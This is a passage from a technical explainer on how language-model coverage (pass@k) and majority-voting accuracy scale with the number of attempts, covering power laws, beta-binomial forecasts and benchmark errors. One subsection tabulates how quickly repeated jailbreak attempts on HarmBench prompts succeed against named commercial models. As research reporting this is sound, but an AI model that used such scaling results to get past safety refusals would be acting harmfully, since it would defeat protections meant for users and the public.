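A fitted formula gives a single forecast only because it assumes a shape for the part the data doesn't cover. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises common ways of fitting these curves and recommends a different statistical model, the beta-binomial, along with extra attempts on hard problems. When Singh and Singh fitted a beta-binomial to the results expected from 64 attempts per problem, it somewhat overestimated the failure rate at 1,000 attempts on MATH and CodeContests. On GSM8K it predicted a failure rate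 of 0.001%, but the actual rate was about 0.2%. Nearly all of that 0.2% came from one hard problem, which the language model solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts. It solved every other problem more than 20% of the time.

### Models of one family trace similar curves

Brown and colleagues also found that models from the same family have coverage curves of similar shape on a given benchmark. They took the best single-attempt coverage in each family as a reference level and shifted every curve left along the logarithmic axis until it reached that level at k = 1. The shifted curves nearly coincided. Shifting a curve along this axis multiplies the number of attempts by a constant, so if one model needs ten times as many attempts to go from 20% to 40% coverage, a larger model in the same family does too, though it reaches 20% in fewer attempts.

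In the formula, models in a family share b and differ in a. The two Llama models roughly fit this pattern on MATH, where b is about 0.42 for the 8B model and 0.46 for the 70B.

Later work suggests that b does change as models improve. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 17 billion parameters at many compute budgets. On the HumanEval coding problems, they found the same kind of power law in k, but with a steeper slope for models with more training compute. Their formula therefore includes an interaction between training compute and k, which would be zero if the curves were exact sideways copies. They fitted the formula on at most 32 attempts, a tiny part of the range in *Large Language Monkeys*, so both findings may be good approximations over the ranges tested.

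### A small model with many attempts, or a large one with few

An attempt by a small model takes less computation than one by a large model, so a fair comparison holds total computation fixed. The number of arithmetic operations per token is roughly twice the number of parameters, so an attempt by Llama-3-70B takes about nine times as much computation as one of the same length by Llama-3-8B. Brown and colleagues found that, at equal computation, the 8B model always had higher coverage on MATH, GSM8K and MiniF2F, but the 70B model was almost always the better choice on CodeContests.

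In the fitted curves for MATH, the 70B model covers 80.7% of the problems with 16 attempts, and the 8B model needs about 70 attempts to match that. The 8B model needs roughly 6,000 attempts to match the 70B model's coverage at 1,000. It therefore needs four to six times as many attempts, but each costs about a ninth as much.

The slow growth of coverage on CodeContests probably explains the exception. When b = 0.09, raising coverage from 21% to 29% takes more than ten times as many attempts, whereas with b = 0.42 it takes less than twice as many. If the 8B model's coverage grows as slowly as the 70B's, closing even a modest gap between them takes more attempts than the 8B model's lower price can pay for.

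On SWE-bench Lite, the comparison was in dollars, at 2024 prices and with the same agent software:

| Model | Attempts per problem | Problems solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

All these comparisons take the models as given, but Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked which model a developer should train, given one budget for training and another for attempts. The usual rule for getting the most from a training budget is to use about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They found that a developer who plans for repeated attempts should train a much smaller model on far more text per parameter. On a set of simple arithmetic questions, a 37-million-parameter model with about 27 attempts reached 57.9% coverage.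 With the same two budgets, the best conventionally trained model had 901 million parameters, was limited to one attempt, and reached 18.4%.

The small, heavily trained models did better on all eight tasks, but neither group scored above 1.5% on three of them, and every model in the study had fewer than a billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues leave larger models to future work, and the CodeContests result is a reason to expect exceptions to this pattern among those models.

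Each comparison also counts a correct attempt as useful even if no one can identify it as correct. On MiniF2F, the Lean checker can identify correct proofs, so the 8B model's advantage is usable in practice. On MATH and GSM8K, a user would still have to find the correct answer among thousands of attempts.

### Coverage rises while selection stands still

Brown and colleagues tried three ways of finding that answer without an answer key: a majority vote, the single answer that a reward model rated highest, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. The reward model had 8 billion parameters and ranked highly on the reasoning part of a public leaderboard. All three stopped improving at around 100 attempts.

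For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000, while the selection method that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4%. At 10,000 attempts, the model had produced a correct answer to 126 of the 128 problems, but that method returned one for only about 53. Voting stops improving because a rare correct answer cannot change which answer is most common. The reward model could in principle have picked out rare correct answers, but it failed to.

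The same attempts therefore produce one curve that climbs almost to 100% and another that is flat from about 100 attempts onwards. When two papers disagree about whether more attempts help on MATH, they may be plotting different quantities.

### Do lucky guesses inflate coverage?

On GSM8K and MATH, the grader checks only the final answer, so a solution full of mistakes counts as correct if it happens to end on the right number. As with multiple-choice questions, drawing many samples makes it more likely that at least one is right by chance.

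To see how common this was, Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning from Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had reached the listed answer on GSM8K. They took three from each problem they sampled, and grouped the problems by how often the model solved them:

| Single-attempt success rate | Chains read | Sound reasoning | Faulty reasoning | Wrong answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
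| 10–25% | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Over 90% of the chains were sound, and faulty ones were uncommon even on problems that the model rarely solved. This is decent evidence that lucky guesses contribute little to the GSM8K curve. Correct answers mostly come with correct reasoning, so a good enough verifier could use the reasoning to identify them.

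The check leaves open whether correct answers on MATH come from valid reasoning or guessing. Coverage gains on MATH at large budgets come from problems with success rates far below 10%, while the lowest group in the table contains only five problems, all at grade-school level. Pythia-160M's results are the most doubtful, and nobody in the study graded its reasoning. Its single-attempt success rate on MATH is 0.27%, and many MATH answers are small whole numbers, so guessing could account for a good part of its 57% coverage.

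The MiniF2F results are better evidence that the gains are more than luck, because Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Coverage still rose with more attempts, and both Llama models eventually exceeded GPT-4o's single-attempt score.

### How flaws in a benchmark bend its curve

The three chains in the last column of the table came from a GSM8K problem about a man betting on horses. He loses $5 on the first race, wins $11 on the second, and loses 1.5 times those winnings on the third. The third loss is $16.50, but the answer key uses $15, so it gives his average loss as $3 per race instead of $3.50.

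This was the only GSM8K problem that Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed to solve in 10,000 attempts, so the error kept the model's coverage at 127 out of 128. (The released data for this model cover 127 problems, all solved at least once, so the missing one is presumably this one.) The weaker 8B model matched the wrong key at least three times, which raised its coverage.

Other researchers have found many more such errors. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised fifteen popular benchmarks and described label errors as pervasive. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports invalid GSM8K questions that an earlier clean-up had missed, some because they were ambiguous and others because of faults in the grading. Because of such errors, Krajewski and colleagues offer a version of their accuracy formula with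 a ceiling below 100%.

SWE-bench Lite has unreliable tests for 34 of its 300 problems (11.3%), meaning that they sometimes passed and sometimes failed the same code. For 30 of them, this happened even with the benchmark's own reference solution. Two of the problems involve Python sets, which have no fixed order, so code that doesn't sort the elements passes on some runs by luck. With 250 attempts, a wrong edit has many chances to pass this way. Brown and colleagues ran the unreliable tests 11 times on each attempt and took the majority result. They also recalculated the curve without the 34 problems and found the same trend, so unreliable tests do not explain the rise to 56%.

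CodeContests has a more serious problem, because its tests reject many correct programs. Of the 122 test problems that come with Python solutions, 35 have at least one supposedly correct solution that fails the tests. Some of these problems allow several valid outputs but have tests that accept only one. Others have test inputs that break the problem's rules, such as a zero where the description specifies a positive number. The benchmark's creators made many of the tests by automatically altering existing ones, and *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that only 67.1% of the 1.18 million tests generated this way were valid.

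Tests of this kind can distort the coverage curve in two opposite ways. If they reject every correct program, the problem is impossible to pass and coverage has a false ceiling. If they accept only the correct programs that happen to print one particular output, the problem looks harder than it is. For example, if a model writes a correct program in one attempt out of 10 and the tests accept one correct program in 50, its measured success rate is 0.2%, and the problem takes about 500 attempts instead of about 10. Some of the steady climb on CodeContests may therefore come from the model's programs eventually printing the output that the tests accept.

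Estimates of how much this matters differ widely. Wang and colleagues checked 10,166 problems from the whole dataset against real submissions, and for over 4,000 of them the tests rejected at least 90% of correct programs. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *CodeContests-O* that the original tests accept 85.2% of correct programs on average, which is hard to reconcile with that result. They had first discarded supposedly correct programs that failed the public tests, which may explain part of the difference. They also found that the tests accept 18.5% of incorrect programs, which would raise coverage. Neither team reports results for the 140 problems in *Large Language Monkeys*, so it is unclear how many of the 87 that Llama-3-70B-Instruct never solved were beyond the model and how many had tests that no correct program could pass.

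## How the spread of problem difficulty shapes the curve

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially because each further attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. In the curves in *Large Language Monkeys*, however, the failure rate over a whole benchmark often falls only as a power law, k^(−b), so each doubling of k reduces it by the same factor.

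Llama-3-8B-Instruct failed to solve 33% of the MATH problems in 16 attempts and 17% in 100 attempts. If every problem had been equally hard for it, the 33% failure rate would imply a success probability p of about 0.067 per attempt, and the failure rate after 100 attempts would have been about 0.1%.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues used recorded attempts by the Pythia models on 128 MATH problems to plot the failure rate for each problem separately. Each problem's failure rate fell exponentially with more attempts, so the power law must come from averaging over problems of different difficulty.

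### How exponential curves average into a power law

Let f(p) be the distribution of single-attempt success rates over the problems in a benchmark, and let E stand for an average over those problems. Then

pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k] = 1 − ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1

A problem with a success rate of p per attempt fails all k independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, which is close to 1 when p is far below 1/k and close to 0 when p is far above it. The failure rate after k attempts is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. As k grows, the easier problems contribute less to the failure rate, until it depends almost entirely on the distribution of p near 0.

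Suppose that, for small x, the share of problems with p below x is proportional to x^α. Setting x = 1/k gives a failure rate after k attempts proportional to k^(−α), which is a power law. A smaller α means that more of the hard problems have p very close to zero. Of the problems with p below 0.01, a tenth also have p below 0.001 when α = 1, compared with 56% when α = 0.25. In the second case, making ten times as many attempts still leaves more than half of the failures.

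Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if f(p) is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, the failure rate falls as k^(−b) for large k. They also prove the converse under mild conditions on f.

The Beta distribution makes the calculation exact. It has two parameters, and its formula is

f(p) = p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The average of p is α/(α + β). Multiplying f(p) by (1 − p)^k simply adds k to the exponent of 1 − p, so the integral is another constant of the same kind:

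failure rate = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β) ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · k^(−α) for large k

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. β changes the constant in front but not the exponent, which is α.

Other distributions of p near zero give other curves. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1). If no problem has p below 0.05, the failure rate can't exceed 0.95^k, so it falls exponentially rather than as a power law.

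### Three benchmarks with the same average score

Take three imaginary benchmarks on which a model scores 20% with one attempt. On the first, every problem has p = 0.2. On the second, p follows a Beta distribution with α = 0.25 and β = 1. On the third, the model always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest. The formulas give these coverage figures:

| Distribution of p | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
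|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every problem at 0.2 | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Beta(0.25, 1) | 20% | 50% | 71% | 84% | 91% |
| A fifth at 1, the rest at 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The average score therefore does not determine the trend. One of these three curves saturates almost at once, one keeps rising for thousands of attempts, and one never rises.

The first and third rows are the two extremes for a 20% average. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that spreading out the values of p without changing their average can only lower coverage. This is because (1 − p)^k, the chance that all k attempts fail, is a convex function of p, so the hard problems add more failures than the easy ones remove. Real benchmarks lose a lot of coverage this way. In the *Large Language Monkeys* data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averages 27% on MATH with a single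 attempt. If all the problems were equally hard, 16 attempts would cover 99% of them, but the measured coverage is 67%.

The middle row also shows how slowly the failure rate falls under a power law. With an exponent of α, halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is 16 times as many when α = 0.25. On the first benchmark, halving it takes about three more attempts, however low it already is.

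For the same reason, a benchmark's curve is steep over a range of attempts if many of its problems have matching difficulty, and levels off if few do. Going from 64 attempts to 1,000 mostly adds solutions to problems with p between 1/1,000 and 1/64. In the released data, Singh and Singh counted 23 of the 128 MATH problems in this range for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but only eight for the 70B model, which had already solved most of the others by 64 attempts. For the 70B model, they also found ten of the 140 CodeContests problems and one GSM8K problem in this range.

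### Exponents measured for different models

Schaeffer and colleagues fitted −ln(coverage) = a · k^(−b) to each Pythia model's results on MATH. They fitted the same formula to data from Hughes and colleagues, who tried to jailbreak commercial models with up to 10,000 attempts on each of 159 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. Jailbreaking a model means getting it to comply with a request it should refuse, so coverage here is the share of prompts on which at least one attempt succeeded.

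The last column is worked out from b. At high coverage, −ln(coverage) is close to the failure rate.

| Model | Benchmark | Exponent b | Increase in attempts that halves −ln(coverage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | MATH | 0.194 | 36 times |
| Pythia 160M | MATH | 0.280 | 12 times |
| Pythia 410M | MATH | 0.286 | 11 times |
| Pythia 1B | MATH | 0.315 | 9 times |
| Pythia 2.8B | MATH | 0.336 | 8 times |
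| Pythia 6.9B | MATH | 0.348 | 7 times |
| Pythia 12B | MATH | 0.370 | 7 times |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | HarmBench | 0.256 | 15 times |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | HarmBench | 0.303 | 10 times |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | HarmBench | 0.312 | 9 times |
| GPT-4o | HarmBench | 0.395 | 6 times |
| Claude Opus | HarmBench | 0.448 | 5 times |
| GPT-4o mini | HarmBench | 0.492 | 4 times |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | HarmBench | no power law | – |

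All seven Pythia models attempted the same 128 MATH problems, yet the exponent b nearly doubles from the smallest model to the largest. The exponent therefore depends on both the model and the benchmark. The trend is also evidence that models in one family don't share a value of b.

These fitted exponents need some care because the theorem is about very large k, where coverage is close to its limit. The fitted curve for Pythia 70M reaches only about 26% coverage at 10,000 attempts, so its b may be a poor guide to the distribution near p = 0. As a check, Schaeffer and colleagues also estimated b from the distribution of single-attempt success rates. The two estimates agreed closely for the Pythia models and less well for HarmBench. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect the mismatch arises because Hughes and colleagues stopped testing a prompt after its first success, which distorts the measured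 success rates.

Llama 3 8B Instruct is the exception in the table. The attacker's failure rate against it fell faster than any power law. Attacks succeeded on every prompt within the permitted number of attempts, so the distribution had no long tail of very hard prompts to slow the decline.

Noam Levi's *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) reports exponents of a similar size. It also assumes a Beta distribution, but of failure rates instead of success rates. The parameter corresponding to α was typically about 0.35. Values below 1 seem to be normal.

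Why so many benchmarks have this shape is an open question. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulty, and that researchers may pay more attention to results that follow a neat law.

A real benchmark also has a finite number of problems, so a power law can describe only part of its curve. Once only one problem remains unsolved, the failure rate falls exponentially again, as it does for Llama-3-70B-Instruct on GSM8K.

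### Plateaus and true ceilings

As k grows, coverage approaches 1 − π₀, where π₀ is the share of problems with p = 0. Only those problems create a true ceiling, but a temporary plateau can look the same. Suppose half the problems in a benchmark have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.0001. Coverage is 50.0% at 10 attempts, 50.5% at 100 and 54.8% at 1,000. Most researchers would stop there, but coverage would reach 82% at 10,000 attempts.

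A success rate of exactly zero (p = 0) should be rare, because the softmax rule gives every token some probability, so a model has some chance of writing any text that fits within its length limit. The rate is zero only if no such text would pass, as when a CodeContests problem's tests reject every possible program, or if the sampling software discards unlikely tokens, which is common. In practice, a success rate of one in a trillion has the same effect as zero.

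Data can't always distinguish the two cases. If p is zero for all 87 CodeContests problems that Llama-3-70B-Instruct never solved, its coverage can never exceed 37.9%. But a problem with p = 0.00005 would also have a 61% chance of going unsolved in 10,000 attempts. Singh and Singh tried a standard smoothing rule that assigns about this value to a problem with no successes. The rule changes the coverage estimate at 1,000 attempts only modestly, from 28.7% to 32.2%. If the assigned values were correct, though, 100,000 attempts would solve nearly all 87 problems, and coverage would approach 100%.

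### What n attempts per problem can reveal

Running 10,000 attempts per problem takes a lot of compute, so researchers want to predict coverage at large k from a small number of attempts, n. Singh and Singh prove a limit on how much information such data can contain.

With n attempts at a problem, the number of successes c lies between 0 and n. For a problem picked at random from a benchmark, the probability of exactly c successes is

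C(n, c) · E[p^c · (1 − p)^(n−c)]

Multiplying out the brackets gives powers of p no higher than p^n, so these probabilities depend on the difficulty distribution only through its first n moments, E[p], E[p²] and so on up to E[p^n]. Pass@k depends on (1 − p)^k, which contains powers up to p^k. The data therefore determine every moment needed to calculate pass@k when k is at most n, but not those above the nth when k is larger.

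With n = 1, a single attempt per problem reveals only the average of p, so it cannot distinguish the three imaginary benchmarks above. Two attempts per problem would distinguish those three, but not every pair of benchmarks. For example, a benchmark on which 36% of the problems have p = 5/9 and the rest are impossible has the same first two moments as the Beta(0.25, 1) benchmark. On both, two attempts at a random problem give two successes 11% of the time, one success 18% of the time and none 71% of the time. Yet at 10,000 attempts, coverage is 36% on the first benchmark and 91% on the Beta(0.25, 1) benchmark.

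Testing more problems only makes the estimates of the same two moments more precise. Singh and Singh construct a similar pair for n = 64, in which one distribution leads to a power law and the other eventually to an exponential fall. They also give pairs that match for any chosen n but have different exponents. An exponent fitted to n attempts per problem therefore always depends partly on an assumption about the missing moments.

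How much this matters depends on the benchmark. Singh and Singh give these ranges for Llama-3-70B-Instruct's failure rate at 1,000 attempts, based on its results at 16:

| Benchmark | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.003% | 7.6% | 3.1% |
| GSM8K | 0.21% | 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests | 50% | 78% | 71% |

When many problems have p between 1/k and 1/n, the range may be wide, but its width also depends on the other problems. Singh and Singh kept nine hard problems fixed and changed only the success rates of the 119 easy ones. This changed the relative width of the range by a factor of 28 at 16 attempts and by a factor of more than 10^16 at 64. The easy problems matter because they contribute to the same moments as the hard ones, and some sets of easy-problem success rates make the hard problems' contribution much easier to isolate.

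The theorem applies to pooled counts from a large supply of similar problems. On a fixed benchmark, a researcher can keep each problem's results separate and estimate its p directly, though 16 attempts are too few for a precise estimate if p is small. Singh and Singh found narrow ranges at 64 attempts in all four cases they studied, but they chose those cases deliberately and do not suggest that 64 attempts are enough in general.

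Repeating attempts at the same problems is an inefficient way to measure a model's average score. Bay and Yearick calculate that, because problems differ so much, even unlimited attempts at one problem provide only about as much information as two independent observations. By their formula, 10,000 attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct at each of 128 MATH problems would estimate its average score on problems of that kind about as precisely as one attempt at each of 270 different problems. An evaluation designed to measure average accuracy will therefore often have too few attempts per problem to show how coverage grows.

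### Forecasts that assume a shape

A forecast beyond n attempts needs an assumption about the distribution of problem difficulty. In the most common method, researchers leave this assumption unstated. They calculate coverage at each k up to n, plot −ln(coverage) against k on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line and extend it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, by Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, explains why this often goes wrong. Ordinary regression assumes independent points with equal noise, but these points are not independent, because they all come from the same attempts, and some are much noisier than others.

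A more basic difficulty is that the power law may not have begun yet. Suppose the failure rate after k attempts is 0.8/k + 0.05/k^0.2. Up to about 32 attempts, the first term is larger and the failure rate seems to fall quickly. By 1,000 attempts, the second term is nearly 16 times the first, and the failure rate falls far more slowly than you would expect from the early points. In tests on real data, the extended line often predicted coverage above 100%.

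Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that p follows a Beta distribution. The number of successes in b attempts then follows what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution:

Pr(s successes in b attempts) = C(b, s) · B(s + α, b − s + β) / B(α, β)

They choose the α and β that make the observed successes most probable and put these values into the formula for pass@k. Schaeffer and colleagues had also fitted a distribution to the success rates, but they first sorted the rates into bins. The later paper, which shares several authors with theirs, reports that binning puts too much weight near p = 0 and makes forecasts of coverage too low.

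The second part of the method is adaptive sampling. The next attempt always goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far or, if several are tied, to whichever of them has had the fewest attempts. A problem that the model solves quickly gets no more attempts until the others have as many successes. The formula above allows a different b for each problem, so the numbers of attempts can be uneven. Hard problems get more attempts because the forecast depends mostly on them. At k = 1,000, it makes almost no difference whether an easy problem has p = 0.25 or 0.75. In a simplified version of the estimation problem, the ideal allocation gives the most attempts to problems with p near 1/(2k), or 1 in 2,000.

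The researchers tested the method on MATH, CodeContests and AdvBench (a set of harmful requests), with 10,000 attempts per problem as the reference. They used at most about 100 attempts per problem to forecast coverage at up to 1,000. Their forecasts were closer to the measured values than those of the alternative methods across the models and datasets, and for some models their mean squared error was less than a tenth as large.

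Kazdan and colleagues could not easily isolate how much of this came from adaptive sampling on the real datasets, so they ran simulations. With 64 problems, p spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only 256 attempts in total, adaptive sampling cut the squared error of the beta-binomial forecast by about two-thirds. It also helped when half the problems had p = 0.3 and the other half were impossible. With equal sampling, it was unclear whether the second half were impossible or just hard, and the forecasts were too optimistic. When most problems are hard, adaptive sampling makes little difference because it spreads the attempts almost evenly.

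A Beta distribution assumes that no problems have exactly p = 0, so its forecasts always approach 100% as attempts increase. It can also miss an isolated hard problem, as Singh and Singh found on GSM8K. On MATH, they overestimated the failure rate, but by an amount tolerable for many purposes. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they predicted 8.7% at 1,000 attempts, against about 6.6% in the full data. The evidence for the method is its good predictions on a handful of datasets, at up to 1,000 attempts. Kazdan and colleagues note that AI companies need forecasts for numbers of attempts several orders of magnitude larger.

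### Moving attempts between problems

So far, every problem has received the same k attempts, except in the adaptive forecasts. When the total number of attempts is fixed and the list of problems is long, dividing the attempts unevenly can solve more problems. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) measures how many different problems a model solves for a given total number of attempts, and proposes a simple rule, called reset-and-discard, to increase that number. The model attempts each problem once, then keeps cycling through the ones it hasn't solved, making one attempt at each per cycle.

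The rule works because a failed attempt is evidence that the problem is hard. On the Beta(0.25, 1) benchmark, an attempt at a new problem succeeds 20% of the time. After one failure, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 11%, and after ten it is 2.2%. The chance falls because the problems still unsolved after ten attempts are mostly hard, not because any problem has changed. Trying a new problem is therefore better than retrying one the model has failed. Meir and colleagues prove that, when nobody knows the difficulties in advance, switching problems after every attempt is the best policy for any distribution of difficulty.

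An alternative to reset-and-discard is to keep attempting each problem until it is solved before starting the next. This scales poorly when the power-law exponent α is below 1, because the average number of attempts needed to solve a random problem is then infinite. With an unlimited supply of problems, the number solved grows only as t^α, where t is the total number of attempts. At α = 0.25, doubling the number of solved problems takes 16 times as many attempts. With reset-and-discard, the number solved grows in proportion to t, since there is always a fresh problem to try.

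If the list of problems is finite, the easy ones run out and progress slows again. After n rounds, each problem has had up to n attempts, so coverage equals pass@n. Both policies eventually reach the same coverage.

The experiments replayed recorded attempts in different orders. On GSM8K, a small Llama model solved 81% of the problems in the first round of reset-and-discard, while solving to completion reached 34% with the same number of attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, using the agent runs that Brown and colleagues released, reset-and-discard needed 17 to 36 times fewer attempts to reach the same coverage.

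These savings are large partly because they are measured against a policy that few people would choose. A common alternative is to allow each problem at most n attempts and move on after a success. Over a complete list, that takes as many attempts as n rounds of reset-and-discard and solves the same number of problems on average. The advantage of reset-and-discard over such a cap is that nobody has to choose n in advance, and stopping early still leaves the easy problems solved. Both approaches need a checker to recognise a success. Meir and colleagues show that reset-and-discard remains the best policy even with an unreliable checker, as long as the checker's false-positive and false-negative rates sum to less than 1.

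The rounds can also be used to estimate α. If p follows a Beta distribution, the share of the remaining problems that the model solves in the next round, after n rounds, is α/(α + β + n). The number of unsolved problems divided by the number solved in the next round then grows linearly with n, with slope 1/α. For Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval, the first 15 rounds gave α = 0.34, the same as the value from the pass@k curve at high k. The method takes little compute because it stops attempting problems once they are solved, but it too assumes that p follows a Beta distribution among the unsolved problems.

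## Self-consistency: why voting stops improving

Unlike reset-and-discard, majority voting (also called self-consistency) doesn't need a checker to recognise a success, because it returns the most common final answer. It uses only the final answers, so the limit of its accuracy is easy to work out. On many benchmarks that limit is well below coverage.

### The original method

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, gave the model a few worked examples with the reasoning written out, so that it would reason step by step too. They drew 40 solutions to each question, ignored the reasoning and counted the final answers. They expected correct lines of reasoning to agree on an answer more often than mistaken ones. These are the results for PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, compared with a single solution at zero temperature:

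| Benchmark | Single solution | Vote among 40 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 79.0% | 86.6% |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.0% | 80.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 85.2% | 88.7% |

Accuracy was highest with 40 samples, the most Wang and colleagues tried, but it rose slowly as the number of samples approached 40. They suggested starting with 5 or 10, which gave most of the gain. Part of the early rise makes up for the accuracy lost by sampling randomly. On AQuA, the 20-billion-parameter model UL2 scored 23.6% at zero temperature but 19.7% with one random sample. Voting among five samples raised accuracy to 24.9%, and voting among ten raised it to 25.3%.

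"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" also tested weighting each vote by the probability the model gave the solution, adjusted for length. PaLM scored 74.1% on GSM8K this way, no better than with a plain count, because it gave all its solutions nearly the same probability.

### The modal-answer ceiling

On a given problem, a model gives each possible answer with some fixed probability. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the vote almost always returns the most probable answer, or modal answer. Accuracy on that problem tends to 100% if the modal answer is right and to zero if it is wrong. Over a whole benchmark, voting accuracy therefore tends to the share of problems whose modal answer is right. Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling.

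Take a benchmark with two problems. On problem A, the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and two wrong answers 30% each. On problem B, it gives the right answer 30% of the time, one wrong answer 45% and another 25%. If the system picks at random when answers tie, the chances of a correct result are:

| Samples | Vote on A | Vote on B | Average for voting | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
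| 1 | 40% | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| 5 | 45% | 27% | 36% | 88% |
| 25 | 59% | 17% | 38% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 81% | 4% | 43% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 50% | over 99.9% |

Average voting accuracy starts at 35% and approaches 50%, while coverage approaches 100%. The right answer to A wins if it gets more votes than any other answer, even without a majority. On B, almost any 25 samples include the right answer, but drawing more samples makes the system less likely to return it.

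### How quickly the vote settles

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, proved that expected voting accuracy approaches its limit exponentially fast:

expected accuracy with n samples = limit − O(c^(−n)), for some constant c greater than 1

The last term stands for a gap whose size is at most a constant times c^(−n). The gap can be positive or negative, since accuracy on a problem like B approaches its limit from above. Convergence is exponential but can still be slow if c is barely above 1.

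For a single problem, a standard probability bound shows what determines the speed. If the modal answer has probability p₁ and a rival has p₂, the chance that the rival gets at least as many votes is at most

(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)^n

With p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.1, this bound halves about every two extra samples. On problem A, where p₁ = 0.4 and p₂ = 0.3, it halves about every 96. A benchmark's curve therefore flattens early if the model strongly favours one answer on most problems, and late if its top two answers often have similar probabilities.

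This fits the measurements of Wu and colleagues, in which accuracy levelled off early on GSM8K and later on MATH. They attribute the difference to models spreading their probability over more answers when problems are harder. Their experiments weighted votes by a reward model's scores, a case covered by a second theorem. The limit then depends on which answer has the highest probability after weighting by the scores, and accuracy again approaches the limit exponentially.

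### When more votes lower accuracy

On problem B, accuracy falls from 30% towards zero as votes are added. Accuracy on a whole benchmark can also fall if it contains enough problems like B. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) reports benchmarks on which accuracy rose with the first few votes and then fell. One was AVeriTeC, a fact-checking benchmark with four possible verdicts for each claim. On the 500 claims tested, GPT-3.5's accuracy peaked somewhere between 2 and 1,000 votes. On one of the hard claims, the model gave the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so a large vote would almost always choose the wrong verdict.

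They explain the rise and fall with a simple model of questions that have two possible answers. A share α of the questions are easy, with single-attempt success rate p₁ above ½, and the rest are hard, with p₂ below ½. When the number of votes goes from K to K + 2, with K odd, the change in accuracy is proportional to

α(2p₁ − 1)[p₁(1 − p₁)]^M − (1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)[p₂(1 − p₂)]^M, where M = (K + 1)/2

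The first term is the gain on easy questions and the second is the loss on hard ones. Both shrink as K grows, but the term whose p is closer to ½ shrinks more slowly, because p(1 − p) is largest at ½. If p is closer to ½ on the hard questions than on the easy ones, the losses continue after the gains have become negligible.

In one simulation by Chen and colleagues, each sample has a probability p₁ = 0.85 of being correct on an easy question and p₂ = 0.4 on a hard one. If 60% of the questions are easy, accuracy is 67% with one sample and peaks at 71% with five. It then falls to 61% with 101 samples and approaches 60% as more are added, so a large vote does worse than a single attempt. In another simulation, with p₁ = 0.65 and p₂ = 0.1, accuracy falls first and then recovers.

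Voting can also raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions. Bahuguna (*When Self-Consistency Backfires*, 2026) drew 64 samples per question from two small models on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Yet average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

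These results are compatible because the gains on individual questions can be larger than the losses. If the most common answer is wrong, the right one has less than half of the samples, so voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 50 points. The largest losses were 47 and 46 points. With four options, the right answer can be the most common with little more than a quarter of the samples, so voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points. The largest gains were 66 and 70 points. Counting harmed questions also makes voting look worse than it is, because a question whose accuracy falls from 2% to zero counts as much as one that loses 47 points.

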